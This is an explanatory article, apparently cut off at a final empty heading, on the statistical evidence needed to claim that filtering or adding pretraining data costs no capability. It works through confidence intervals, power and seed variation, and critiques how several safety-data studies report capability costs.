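# Statistical evidence needed to claim no capability loss from a change to pretraining data

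## What does a claim of "no capability loss" assert?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents, called the corpus, by adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) until it assigns high probability to each next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. A model's abilities and behavior depend heavily on its corpus, so some developers try to make models safer by removing documents that teach dangerous skills or adding documents that show good conduct. Such a change might also make the model worse at ordinary work, such as answering science questions or writing code. Papers that propose a change often claim that this did not happen. That claim can mean several things, some of which need far more evidence than others.

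### Training stages and changes to the data

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Midtraining follows, with a smaller and more selective mix that often favours mathematics, code and question answering. Post-training then turns this "base model" into an assistant, using example conversations, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family with public training data: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion more to lengthen the texts that the model can handle. The boundaries between stages are loose. Midtraining has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, and some researchers call it annealing.

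A data change is a deliberate difference between two pretraining corpora that are otherwise identical. The simplest kind is filtering, which removes documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched a corpus for terms linked to dual-use biology (knowledge useful for both medicine and weapons), and their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Developers can also add synthetic documents, which are written by other language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) mixed in synthetic stories and articles about AI systems behaving well, at about 1% of tokens. Upsampling means repeating chosen documents so that the model sees them more often than they occur in the source collection, as Ettinger and colleagues did with higher-quality text. Usage of the term varies, and Tice and colleagues call their own additions "upsampling".

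Even with a plain filter, a developer must also decide whether to replace the removed text, and with what. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so they trained their filtered models on part of the remaining text twice. Their comparison therefore estimates the combined effect of removing the biology documents and repeating a little of everything else. Removing the same documents and training on less text would be a different data change, which might cause a different amount of capability loss.

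### The alignment tax

Researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean the capability lost, or the extra computing power or effort used, in making a model safer. A small tax of one kind does not imply a small tax of another. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant trained on human ratings. Training the largest version took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3, the model it was built on. But the default procedure lowered scores on several public benchmarks. Mixing pretraining text into the later training reversed most of these losses, although the model still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading comprehension tests.

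Filtering can also require little computation. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used to review suspect documents took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training. For most data changes, it remains uncertain how much capability the model loses, if any.

An intervention can even improve capability at some model sizes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) tested the effect of placing a prompt that described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before Python coding problems. Smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The effect measured at one model size is therefore a poor guide to the effect at another.

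The size of a capability loss matters because developers mostly choose their own safety methods, with their competitors in mind. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that a technique with a high "tax", meaning a large loss of capability, "might not see adoption", and that a tax gives people a reason to use models that are less aligned and more capable. If a study misses a real drop, developers build it into their models and may abandon the method when they find out. If a study mistakes noise for a drop, a useful method goes unused.

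### How researchers measure capability

Held-out loss is the model's average prediction error on text that the developers kept out of training. For a text of T tokens it equals

−(1/T) × Σ ln p(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a held-out loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. At a probability of 1/2 the figure would be 0.69. Lower is better.

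Held-out loss gives little direct evidence of whether a model can pass a biology exam, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks for base models usually use multiple-choice questions, which can be posed in two formats. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a school question about what the Earth's core mainly consists of. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists basalt, iron, magma and quartz under the letters A to D, and the evaluator checks whether the model predicts "B". In the cloze format, the prompt lists no options. The evaluator measures the probability that the model assigns to the words of each answer when they follow the question, and counts the question as correct if "iron" scores highest.

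Cloze scoring needs a correction for length because long answers are usually less probable than short ones. Evaluators may divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or compare it with the log-probability of the same answer without the question. Despite this complication, small base models need the cloze format because predicting only an answer's letter is unnatural for a program that has only learned to continue text.

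These choices change scores a lot. Gu and colleagues collected published results for one model, Llama 3 8B, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One source reported 60.2% with cloze scoring, and another reported 78.6% with lettered options. A comparison between a filtered and an unfiltered model therefore has to use the same format for both, and its conclusion applies only to those questions in that format.

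### A small numerical example

A benchmark score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions, and the score as a noisy measurement of the underlying skill. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for computing such error bars, makes the same point.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. The baseline model, trained on the unchanged corpus, gets 600 right (60.0%), and a model trained on a filtered corpus gets 585 right (58.5%). How strongly does this gap of 1.5 percentage points suggest that filtering reduced capability?

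The standard error describes how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For questions marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. That gives about 1.55 points for the baseline and 1.56 for the filtered model. If one treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.55² + 1.56²), or 2.2 points.

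A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from −5.8 to +2.8 points. If researchers repeated the comparison many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

The null hypothesis is the default assumption of no effect, in this case that the two models are equally accurate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. In the example it is about 0.49, so two equally accurate models would show a gap of this size or larger roughly half the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

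When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends analysing the difference between them question by question. This gives a more precise estimate because models tend to get the same questions wrong, and the pairing cancels some of that shared variation. If the correlation between the two sets of answers were 0.5, the standard error would fall to about 1.6 points and the interval would shrink to between −4.5 and +1.5. Another of his corrections often increases the standard error. Several questions about one passage carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions, and allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

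### Three strengths of claim

A paper reporting the example above might say that filtering did not reduce general capabilities. On the weakest reading, this means that the researchers detected no difference, which is true because the interval includes zero. But a worse experiment could easily have produced the same result, since with only 50 questions the interval would have been more than four times as wide. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) explains that a non-significant p-value can occur when two methods are equivalent, but also when the test is too weak to tell them apart.

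A stronger reading is that any difference is smaller than a stated amount. The interval in the example extends down to −4.5, so it supports "less than 5 points worse" but not "less than 2 points worse". Researchers making this kind of claim have to choose a margin, the largest drop that counts as negligible, before they see the results.

The strongest reading is that the data change causes no capability loss at all, and no finite experiment can establish that. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions only halve it. With a million questions instead of a thousand, the paired interval would still extend about a tenth of a point on either side of the estimate, too wide to distinguish a true drop of a twentieth of a point from no drop. The benchmark also leaves some capabilities untested. An experiment can therefore support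 at most the middle claim, with a number in it, for the capabilities it measured.

Writers who claim "no capability loss" probably don't mean exactly zero loss. In that case they have some tolerable amount in mind, and the reader needs to know what it is. Without the number, it is easy to slide from one reading to another. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same experiments in two ways. In their abstract they report "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", which is the weakest claim. In the caption of their opening figure they describe the filtered models as having "unaffected general capabilities", which, taken literally, is the strongest.

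### Two models or two recipes

The example so far has compared two particular trained models, but training is partly random. A number called the random seed determines the parameters' random starting values and the shuffled order of the documents, so a developer who repeats the training with a different seed gets a somewhat different model. A run is one complete training from one seed, and an arm of the experiment is all the runs on the same version of the data.

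Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the "artifact", a single trained model, from the "procedure" that produced it. They trained BERT, an earlier Google language model, 25 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They summarise a procedure by θ, its expected score over all possible seeds, and define the effect of an intervention as δ = θ(changed) − θ(baseline). For a data change, the procedures are two data recipes, and δ is the difference in average score between the models that each could produce. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise treat any machine learning benchmark result as one draw from a distribution, and argue that a fair comparison has to take account of the distributions.

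The distinction changes what counts as more evidence. If the question is whether this filtered model is as accurate as this baseline, more test questions will bring the answer closer. If the question is about the recipes, they help only up to a point. With k independent runs in each arm, the variance of the estimated difference is roughly

2σ²/k + q²,

where σ is the standard deviation of scores between seeds and q is the standard error that comes from having a limited set of questions. Longer benchmarks reduce q and leave the first term alone.

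Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 1 point. With one run per arm, seed variation alone contributes 1.4 points to the standard error, however long the benchmark is. In the example with paired questions, the total standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.1 points, and the interval widens to between −5.6 and +2.6. Because the interval now extends below −5, the claim "less than 5 points worse" is justified for the two models but not for the two recipes. In practice, a researcher with one run per arm also cannot estimate σ from those runs and has to use an estimate from another source.

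Krishnamachari describes the corresponding mistake in network research, where a student simulates a million data packets in a single run and reports a million independent observations, although the run is only one experimental unit. Likewise, when a claim concerns recipes, a single pair of language models is one experimental unit, even if it answers 14,000 questions.

Whether to average over seeds depends on what one wants to explain. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how models change during training, observes that averaging treats the peculiarities of each run as noise. A researcher who wants to know why one run picked up a strange habit would not want to average the habit away. Nor would a company choosing between two finished models that it can download, since it will use one of those models. But a developer deciding whether to filter the next corpus will train a new model from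 a new seed, and so needs a claim about the recipes rather than about the two models in the published comparison. Supporting that claim takes a lot of compute. Tice and colleagues put one run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model at about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI processor.

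## What have pretraining studies reported about capability costs?

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 changed a model's training data to shape its behavior or knowledge and then checked for capability loss. Most of their evidence comes from single pairs of models, with one training run per arm. O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology, and Tice and colleagues added documents about AI systems behaving well. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The other two studies started from models that had already finished pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post, reports the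 results of training a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on the documents from Tice and colleagues.

| Study | Model and training | Data change | Runs per arm | Capability tests | Claim | Test or margin given with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Added documents about AI behavior (about 1%), or removed text about AI | One | Seven benchmarks, after post-training | "minimal safety tax"; average down 2 to 4 points | Neither |
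| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Removed dual-use biology | One | Two subsets of MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA, HellaSwag | "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities" | Neither |
| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion parameters, about 36 billion tokens at the usual 20 per parameter | Removed medical tokens or documents | One per model size | Three subsets of MMLU, Alpaca | "no noticeable degradation" | Neither |
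| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Llama 3.1 8B, about 5 million further tokens | Added documents about animal compassion | One in some experiments | HellaSwag | "no significant changes" | p > 0.05, no margin |
| OpenAI | Size of o4-mini, about 340 million further tokens | Added documents about AI behaving well or badly | One | GPQA Diamond, CodeForces | Models "don't differ significantly" | Test not named, no margin |

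Only Tice and colleagues quantify the loss. No study states a margin, so readers have to decide how large a drop would matter.

### Adding alignment documents

Tice and colleagues also report the clearest drops. They post-trained every model on the same 2.15 million example conversations, then on the same set of about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and ran seven benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, ARC-Easy has school science questions, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, PopQA tests knowledge of facts, and CUTE tests whether a model can work with the individual letters of a word.

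They added the alignment documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, during midtraining only, or in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens after midtraining. In other arms, they used documents in which AI systems behave badly ("misalignment documents"), or added the alignment documents to a corpus with most of its text about AI removed. The table shows the main scores as percentages, with averages recomputed from the rounded scores.

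| Arm | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49.3 |
| Filtered (text about AI removed) | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 47.9 |
| Alignment documents throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 44.7 |
| Alignment documents in midtraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47.1 |
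| Alignment documents after midtraining | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47.4 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51 | 80 | 37 | 54 | 65 | 9 | 26 | 46.0 |
| Filtered, alignment documents throughout | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 46.7 |

Tice and colleagues report "at most a 4 percentage point reduction" in the average score. They seem to have subtracted rounded averages (0.49 and 0.45). Averages recomputed from the individual scores differ by 4.6 points, though rounding in those scores could shift that by a few tenths of a point. The drop is about 2 points for the two arms with late insertion.

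The discrepancy is small, but the average obscures large drops on two benchmarks. When the alignment documents were present throughout, ARC-Easy and PIQA each fell by 11 points, together accounting for over two thirds of the total decline. PIQA offers two options per question, so guessing scores 50% on average. The baseline scored 16 points above that and the changed model only 5, a drop that a developer who cares about this kind of reasoning would not call minimal.

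MMLU followed a different pattern, falling by 2 points when the documents were present throughout and by 6 points in both arms with late insertion. Tice and colleagues write that MMLU remained "largely consistent" and that factual recall therefore did not obviously suffer. This is a fair description of the 2-point drop, but not of the two 6-point drops.

### Did the documents cause the drops?

Question-sampling error cannot explain drops this large. The standard ARC-Easy test set has 2,376 questions, and the usual PIQA set has 1,838. Treating the two models' scores as independent gives a standard error for the difference of about 1.2 points on ARC-Easy and 1.6 on PIQA, so the drops are about nine and seven standard errors. Both would be statistically significant even with 200 questions per benchmark. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, a drop of 6 points is ten standard errors.

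These particular models do worse on these tests than this baseline, but one run per arm is not enough to show that the documents made them worse.

Tice and colleagues trained their baseline by continuing from the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues, so both papers rely on the same baseline pretraining run. If that run happened to turn out unusually well, both papers would overstate the capability loss from their data changes, and they would understate it if the run turned out badly.

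Tice and colleagues suggest that the tuning of their corpus might explain the drops. They trained on DCLM, a public collection of web text whose creators tuned it to produce good scores on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA. Adding any untuned text might therefore lower those scores. The results fit this explanation fairly well. With the alignment documents present throughout, scores fell by an average of 7.3 points on these four benchmarks and 1 point on the other three. If the explanation is right, alignment documents may not be especially harmful, and someone who knows the corpus well could rebalance it to recover the loss. Tice and colleagues expect that "only minor iterations" would be needed.

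But the three untuned benchmarks may have been less able to reveal a loss. The baseline answered only 11% of PopQA correctly, which leaves little room to fall, and IFEval measures a skill that the shared post-training taught directly. The filtered arm also fits the tuning explanation poorly. Tice and colleagues replaced the 9.3% of pretraining documents that the filter flagged with other documents from the corpus. This changed far more of the tuned mix than adding 1% of synthetic text did, yet the four tuned benchmarks fell by less than a point on average. Perhaps the kind of text matters more than the amount, since the replacements came from the same corpus and the synthetic documents did not. One could test this by adding the same amount of synthetic text on an unrelated subject and checking whether the same benchmarks fall. One could also retune the mix with the alignment documents included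 and check whether the scores recover.

The misalignment documents come close to the first of these tests. They have the same formats as the alignment documents and describe similar scenarios, but the AI systems in them make the opposite choice. PIQA scores fell by 12 points with the misalignment documents and by 11 with the alignment documents, so the good behavior in the stories is unlikely to have caused the drop. A more likely cause is something both arms share, such as the style of synthetic text or the way Tice and colleagues rebuilt the training data to include it.

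They also suggest that data order alone might have changed the scores. Adding documents throughout pretraining meant reshuffling the corpus, so these models received all of their training text in a different order from the baseline. Checking this would require retraining the baseline on the same documents in a new order. Even if data order explains the results on ARC-Easy and PIQA, it does not explain the drops on MMLU, because both late-insertion arms continued from the baseline's own pretraining checkpoint. The only randomness that could have affected those arms came from the later stages.

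Tice and colleagues say that the cost of pretraining prevented them from measuring variation between seeds, but their discussion of limitations cites research suggesting that training is "surprisingly stable across seeds". If training is that stable, reshuffling the data should not lower the ARC-Easy score by 11 points, and the added documents are the most likely cause. If seeds vary enough to explain the drop, a single run per arm also cannot show that the capability loss is small.

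The closest thing to a replication is an additional arm in the appendix, in which Tice and colleagues added the alignment documents to the filtered corpus, again throughout training. Compared with the filtered model's scores, ARC-Easy rose from 83 to 84 and PIQA from 65 to 66, so the large drops on those two benchmarks did not recur. But GSM8K fell from 35 to 24, more than twice its drop on the unfiltered corpus. The average fell by only about 1 point. Either the documents' effects depend heavily on how much other text about AI the corpus contains, or much of the change on individual benchmarks was not caused by the documents.

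The PIQA scores, though, are harder to attribute entirely to chance. Among the five models in the table that had separate pretraining runs, the unfiltered baseline and the two models with filtered corpora scored 65 or 66, while the two with synthetic documents added to the unfiltered corpus scored 54 and 55. If chance alone had determined the order, those two would have come last one time in ten. This is mildly suggestive, but anyone who searches seven benchmarks for patterns after seeing the scores should expect to find some that are this unlikely.

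More runs would resolve most of this uncertainty. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one model end to end costs about $35,000, so a second seed for both the baseline and the arm with documents throughout would cost about $70,000. The drop on MMLU would be much cheaper to check, because the arm with documents after midtraining differs from the baseline only by 1 billion tokens of extra training and randomness in post-training. Researchers could repeat those stages several times from the existing checkpoint without paying for pretraining again.

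### Removing documents

Filtering seems to reduce capability less, although there is less evidence for this. In the filtered arm of Tice and colleagues, the recomputed average fell by 1.4 points. Half of that came from CUTE, the test of working with letters, which dropped from 33% to 28%. There is no obvious reason why removing text about AI would make a model worse at spelling, so the drop may be a sign that scores vary by several points between runs for reasons unrelated to the data change.

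O'Brien and colleagues split the MMLU questions they used into two groups. One covers 53 subjects far from the removed text, and the other covers high-school and college biology, which is harmless knowledge close to it. If a filter removes too much, scores on the biology questions should fall first. They also used PIQA, LAMBADA (which asks for the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). They compared one baseline with two filtered models that shared a pretraining filter but differed in midtraining, where the stricter filter removed 9.36% of documents and the milder one 4.96%.

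The body of the paper is more cautious than its abstract. It reports "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities", where "net" means that some scores could have fallen while others rose. The paper also acknowledges some effect in a figure caption, which describes filtering and circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, as having "similarly minor effects on general capabilities".

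Some charts in the paper have error bars, which show how much the results of repeated attacks varied. O'Brien and colleagues ran each attack that uses special prompts three times. They also fine-tuned each model four times on biology text to try to restore the missing knowledge. Every repetition for a given model started from the same pretrained weights, so the error bars don't measure how much a newly pretrained model would differ, or the uncertainty about the effect of filtering.

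Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens and, for comparison, whole documents. For token filtering, they trained a classifier to label medical tokens, then either left those tokens out of the training objective or also replaced them with a placeholder. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but gave multiple-choice tests only to the largest. The smaller models were too weak for the tests to be informative, even without filtering. This is a general problem with small experiments, because a test cannot reveal a capability loss if the baseline model already scores at chance.

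At 1.8 billion parameters, they report "no noticeable degradation" on the MMLU subjects that they wanted to preserve. According to the figure caption, token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology but had "no effect" on other science and technology subjects or on subjects outside science. The biology result is expected, since biology is closely related to medicine and any classifier will remove some of it by mistake. "No effect" is much too strong a claim for a comparison between single models. A model this small may also score only modestly above guessing on MMLU, in which case a real loss of knowledge would lower its score only slightly.

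Rathi and Radford also tested open-ended answers. They had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade responses to the non-medical questions in Alpaca, a set of general instructions, for relevance, coherence and correctness, and saw "no major performance hit". They used three seeds in one experiment, where they taught finished models to refuse medical questions. Those seeds changed only the refusal training, so the results do not show how much the models would vary if pretraining were repeated.

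Their range of model sizes could partly make up for this. If a filter consistently reduces capability, the reduction should appear at several sizes, whereas one unlucky run would affect only one size. But this helps only with held-out loss, which Rathi and Radford measured for the whole series. The multiple-choice and open-ended results depend on the largest models alone.

### Adding documents to a pretrained model

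One might expect little damage from training an existing model on a few extra documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 2,500 to 5,400 synthetic documents, depending on the experiment. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Their only capability test was HellaSwag, which showed no significant change (p > 0.05).

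If the study used the full standard set of about 10,000 HellaSwag questions, its result would be reasonably informative about the two models it compared, because a gap larger than about 1.5 points would probably have been statistically significant. But HellaSwag covers one narrow skill, and a model could lose some of its ability in mathematics or programming without a change in its score.

The claim is also stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the results. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report "no significant changes" in the results section, but "no degradation in standard safety benchmarks or capabilities" in the abstract. In the conclusion, they write that the increase in compassion does not have "harmful side effects on capabilities". One non-significant benchmark does not justify either of the stronger statements. They acknowledge running many statistical comparisons without correcting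 for the number of tests, but that is not the main weakness of this claim, because a correction would make it even easier to get a non-significant result.

OpenAI used more data, with 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in each of two arms. One model was trained on the alignment documents, another on the misalignment documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same reasoning post-training, which covered mathematics, coding and question answering but included no safety training. Comparing the first two models better isolates the effect of the documents' content, because both received the same amount of additional text. A difference between either of them and the third model could come from the content or from the extra training.

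The researchers then tested all three on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on programming problems from the competition site CodeForces. They concluded that the models scored about as well as expected for their size and did not "differ significantly" in general capabilities. The post gives neither the scores nor the statistical test, so readers cannot tell how large a drop the results rule out. It is also unclear how much the reasoning training contributed to the scores, since it covered the same skills that the two benchmarks measure and might have repaired an earlier loss.

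GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, which limits how small a difference the experiment could have detected. If two models each answer about 80% correctly, with one attempt per question, the 95% confidence interval for their difference extends about 8 points in each direction. Using several attempts per question, or comparing the models question by question, would narrow the interval somewhat. MMLU scores fell by 6 points when Tice and colleagues added their alignment documents during midtraining. Without either change, a drop of that size on GPQA Diamond would usually not be statistically significant.

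## Why is a non-significant drop weak evidence that nothing was lost?

A non-significant result means the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but they are also consistent with many other differences. Equal accuracy is singled out only because the researchers chose it as the null hypothesis. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the paired interval ran from −4.5 to +1.5 points, so a true drop of 1 or even 4 points also fits the data.

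Medical statisticians have complained about this mistake for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the classic statement of the problem. One of its examples is a trial that compared a drug with an injection for patients with bleeding veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. If the treatments had differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, about the same as if the treatments had been identical. The researchers concluded that the two were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

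Language model evaluations often find no significant difference but cannot rule out a real one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed copy, which stores the same parameters less precisely to save memory. The difference was not significant in 1,317 of them, but in 1,207 of those (92%), the data could not rule out a difference of 2 points either. Many of the comparisons used few questions.

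### The smallest drop that a benchmark can detect

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment detects with a stated power, usually 80%. When two models answer the same questions, the minimum detectable effect depends on the number of questions, n, and the disagreement rate, d, which is the share of questions that exactly one model gets right.

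The observed drop is the average, over n questions, of a value that is +1 if only the baseline answers correctly, −1 if only the changed model does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The variance of a single value is the disagreement rate d minus the square of the true drop. For a drop of 3 points, that square is 0.0009, which is negligible next to a disagreement rate of 0.15, so the standard error of the observed drop is about √(d/n).

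At the usual 5% level, a drop is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true drop of exactly that size would produce a significant result only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to land below the true value as above it. To reach 80% power, the true drop has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, since a normally distributed estimate falls further than that below the truth in 20% of experiments. This gives

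minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n) = 2.8 × √(d/n).

With 1,000 questions and 15% disagreement, the standard error is 1.22 points. An observed drop has to exceed 2.4 points to be significant, and the minimum detectable effect is 3.4 points. A researcher who cares only about drops could use a one-sided test, which lowers the minimum detectable effect to about 3.0 points.

The disagreement rate is hard to know in advance. The median in Singh's collection was 12%, with 14% on MMLU and less than 5% on HellaSwag. But those figures compare models with compressed copies from the same training run, and two separately pretrained models probably disagree more often. The table applies the formula to the standard sizes of some benchmarks from the previous section.

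| Benchmark | Questions | Minimum detectable effect at 15% disagreement | At 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 7.7 points | 10.9 points |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| HellaSwag | about 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

These figures cover only question-sampling error, and seed variation adds more error if the claim is about data recipes. If the two models disagree on 15% of questions, detecting a 1-point drop takes about 11,800 questions, and detecting a half-point drop takes about 47,000.

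Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, recommend doing this calculation before running an evaluation. They applied it to their own comparison of four models with compressed copies, which used 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. At an assumed disagreement rate of 10%, the minimum detectable effect was 4.0 points, and all 16 observed differences were smaller. They do not call those differences zero. At 5% disagreement, the threshold would have been 2.8 points, and one of the 16 differences, a drop of 3.2 points, would have exceeded it. They could not determine which rate was correct because they had not kept the models' answers to individual questions.

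### Pairing questions and repeating answers

The formula also shows how much a researcher gains by comparing the models question by question. If two models each got 60% of questions right and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of questions (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The minimum detectable effect with 1,000 questions would be 6.1 points instead of 3.4. Real models disagree less than that. Miller expresses the gain from pairing as

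variance of the difference = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B))/n,

where A and B are the two models' scores on a question. The covariance is positive when they succeed on the same questions, and an analyst who compares only the two overall percentages throws that term away. Across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that paired tests needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than unpaired ones.

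Kotawala also warns against taking the sample size that several common power calculators return for unpaired data and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models. This shortcut makes a study look better planned than it is. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions with three of the five calculators and formulas he tried, when the correct number is 1,028.

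Pairing leaves another source of noise in place. When a model writes out an answer, it usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this "prediction noise", as opposed to the "data noise" that comes from having a finite set of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the prediction noise. In Miller's version of the formula, the minimum detectable effect is

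2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/n).

Here K is the number of answers per question, σ² is the average variance of a single answer from each model, and ω² is the variance across questions in the gap between the two models' true success rates. Miller works through a hypothetical benchmark of 198 questions with ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6 for both models. Going from one answer per question to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6 points, because extra answers don't reduce ω². Detecting a smaller effect requires more questions.

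Miller advises against removing the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable token, because this changes the behavior under study and can increase the variation between questions. In one of his examples, it triples the variance that remains after unlimited repetition. Repeating questions does not help with the multiple-choice scoring that researchers use for most base models, because that scoring gives the same result every time.

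### Low power in earlier language research

Many published comparisons of language models have been underpowered. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) examined papers that reported results on GLUE, a collection of English language tests. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.0 point for a test to have 80% power. The average improvement that papers claimed was 0.57 points. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the required improvement was 1.6 points and the average claimed was 0.6. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the published comparisons in their sample had adequate power.

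Those papers were meant to show improvements, so low power made their claims harder to support, at least when they included a significance test. Low power helps an author who wants to show that a data change caused no capability loss, since a smaller benchmark makes a non-significant result more likely.

Low power also inflates the drops that reach significance. With 1,000 questions and 15% disagreement, an observed drop must exceed 2.4 points to be significant. If the true drop is 1 point, every experiment that finds a significant drop will overstate its size by more than a factor of two. A reader should therefore be wary of large drops on small benchmarks.

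Card and colleagues advise against calculating power after an experiment using the observed difference. This "observed power" adds no information beyond the p-value, because it is always about 50% for a result exactly at the 5% threshold and always lower for a non-significant one. It is more useful to calculate the power for the smallest drop that would change a developer's decision.

### How far a null result should move belief

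Power also determines how much a reader learns from a non-significant result. The likelihood ratio compares how probable that result is under two hypotheses. If there is no drop, a test at the 5% level gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. If there is a drop of a given size, it does so with probability one minus the power. The ratio in favor of "no drop" is therefore

0.95/(1 − power).

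With 20% power to detect a given difference, a non-significant result is about 1.2 times as likely if there is no difference as it is if that difference exists. With 80% power, it is 4.75 times as likely. In the trial with 100 patients, power was 5% and the ratio was exactly 1, so the non-significant result should not have changed anyone's opinion about a difference of that size.

Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, which can be converted to a probability. If a developer initially thinks that a drop of a certain size and no drop at all are equally likely, a non-significant result at 80% power lowers the probability of the drop from 50% to 17%. At 20% power, the probability falls only to 46%. A developer who began at 80%, perhaps because the filter removed a lot of related text, would end up at 46% with 80% power and 77% with 20% power.

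The same experiment can provide strong evidence against a large drop but almost none against a small one. The table below compares each size of drop with no drop, starting from 50%, for 1,000 questions and 15% disagreement.

| True drop | Power | Likelihood ratio for "no drop" | Probability of the drop after a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 13% | 1.1 | 48% |
| 2 points | 37% | 1.5 | 40% |
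| 3 points | 69% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 4 points | 90% | 9.9 | 9% |
| 5 points | 98% | 56 | 2% |

This calculation uses only the fact that the result was not significant. If the paper gives the observed drop, the reader can also compare how probable that drop would be if the true drop were zero or 3 points. In the same experiment, an observed drop of 1.5 points is halfway between the two, so it is equally probable under both and favors neither. An observed drop of zero is about 20 times more probable if there is no true drop. An observed drop of 2.3 points is about five times more probable if the true drop is 3 points, although it is still not significant. If a paper reports all of these only as "no significant difference", readers lose most of this information, including evidence that may point to a real capability loss.

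### Several benchmarks at once

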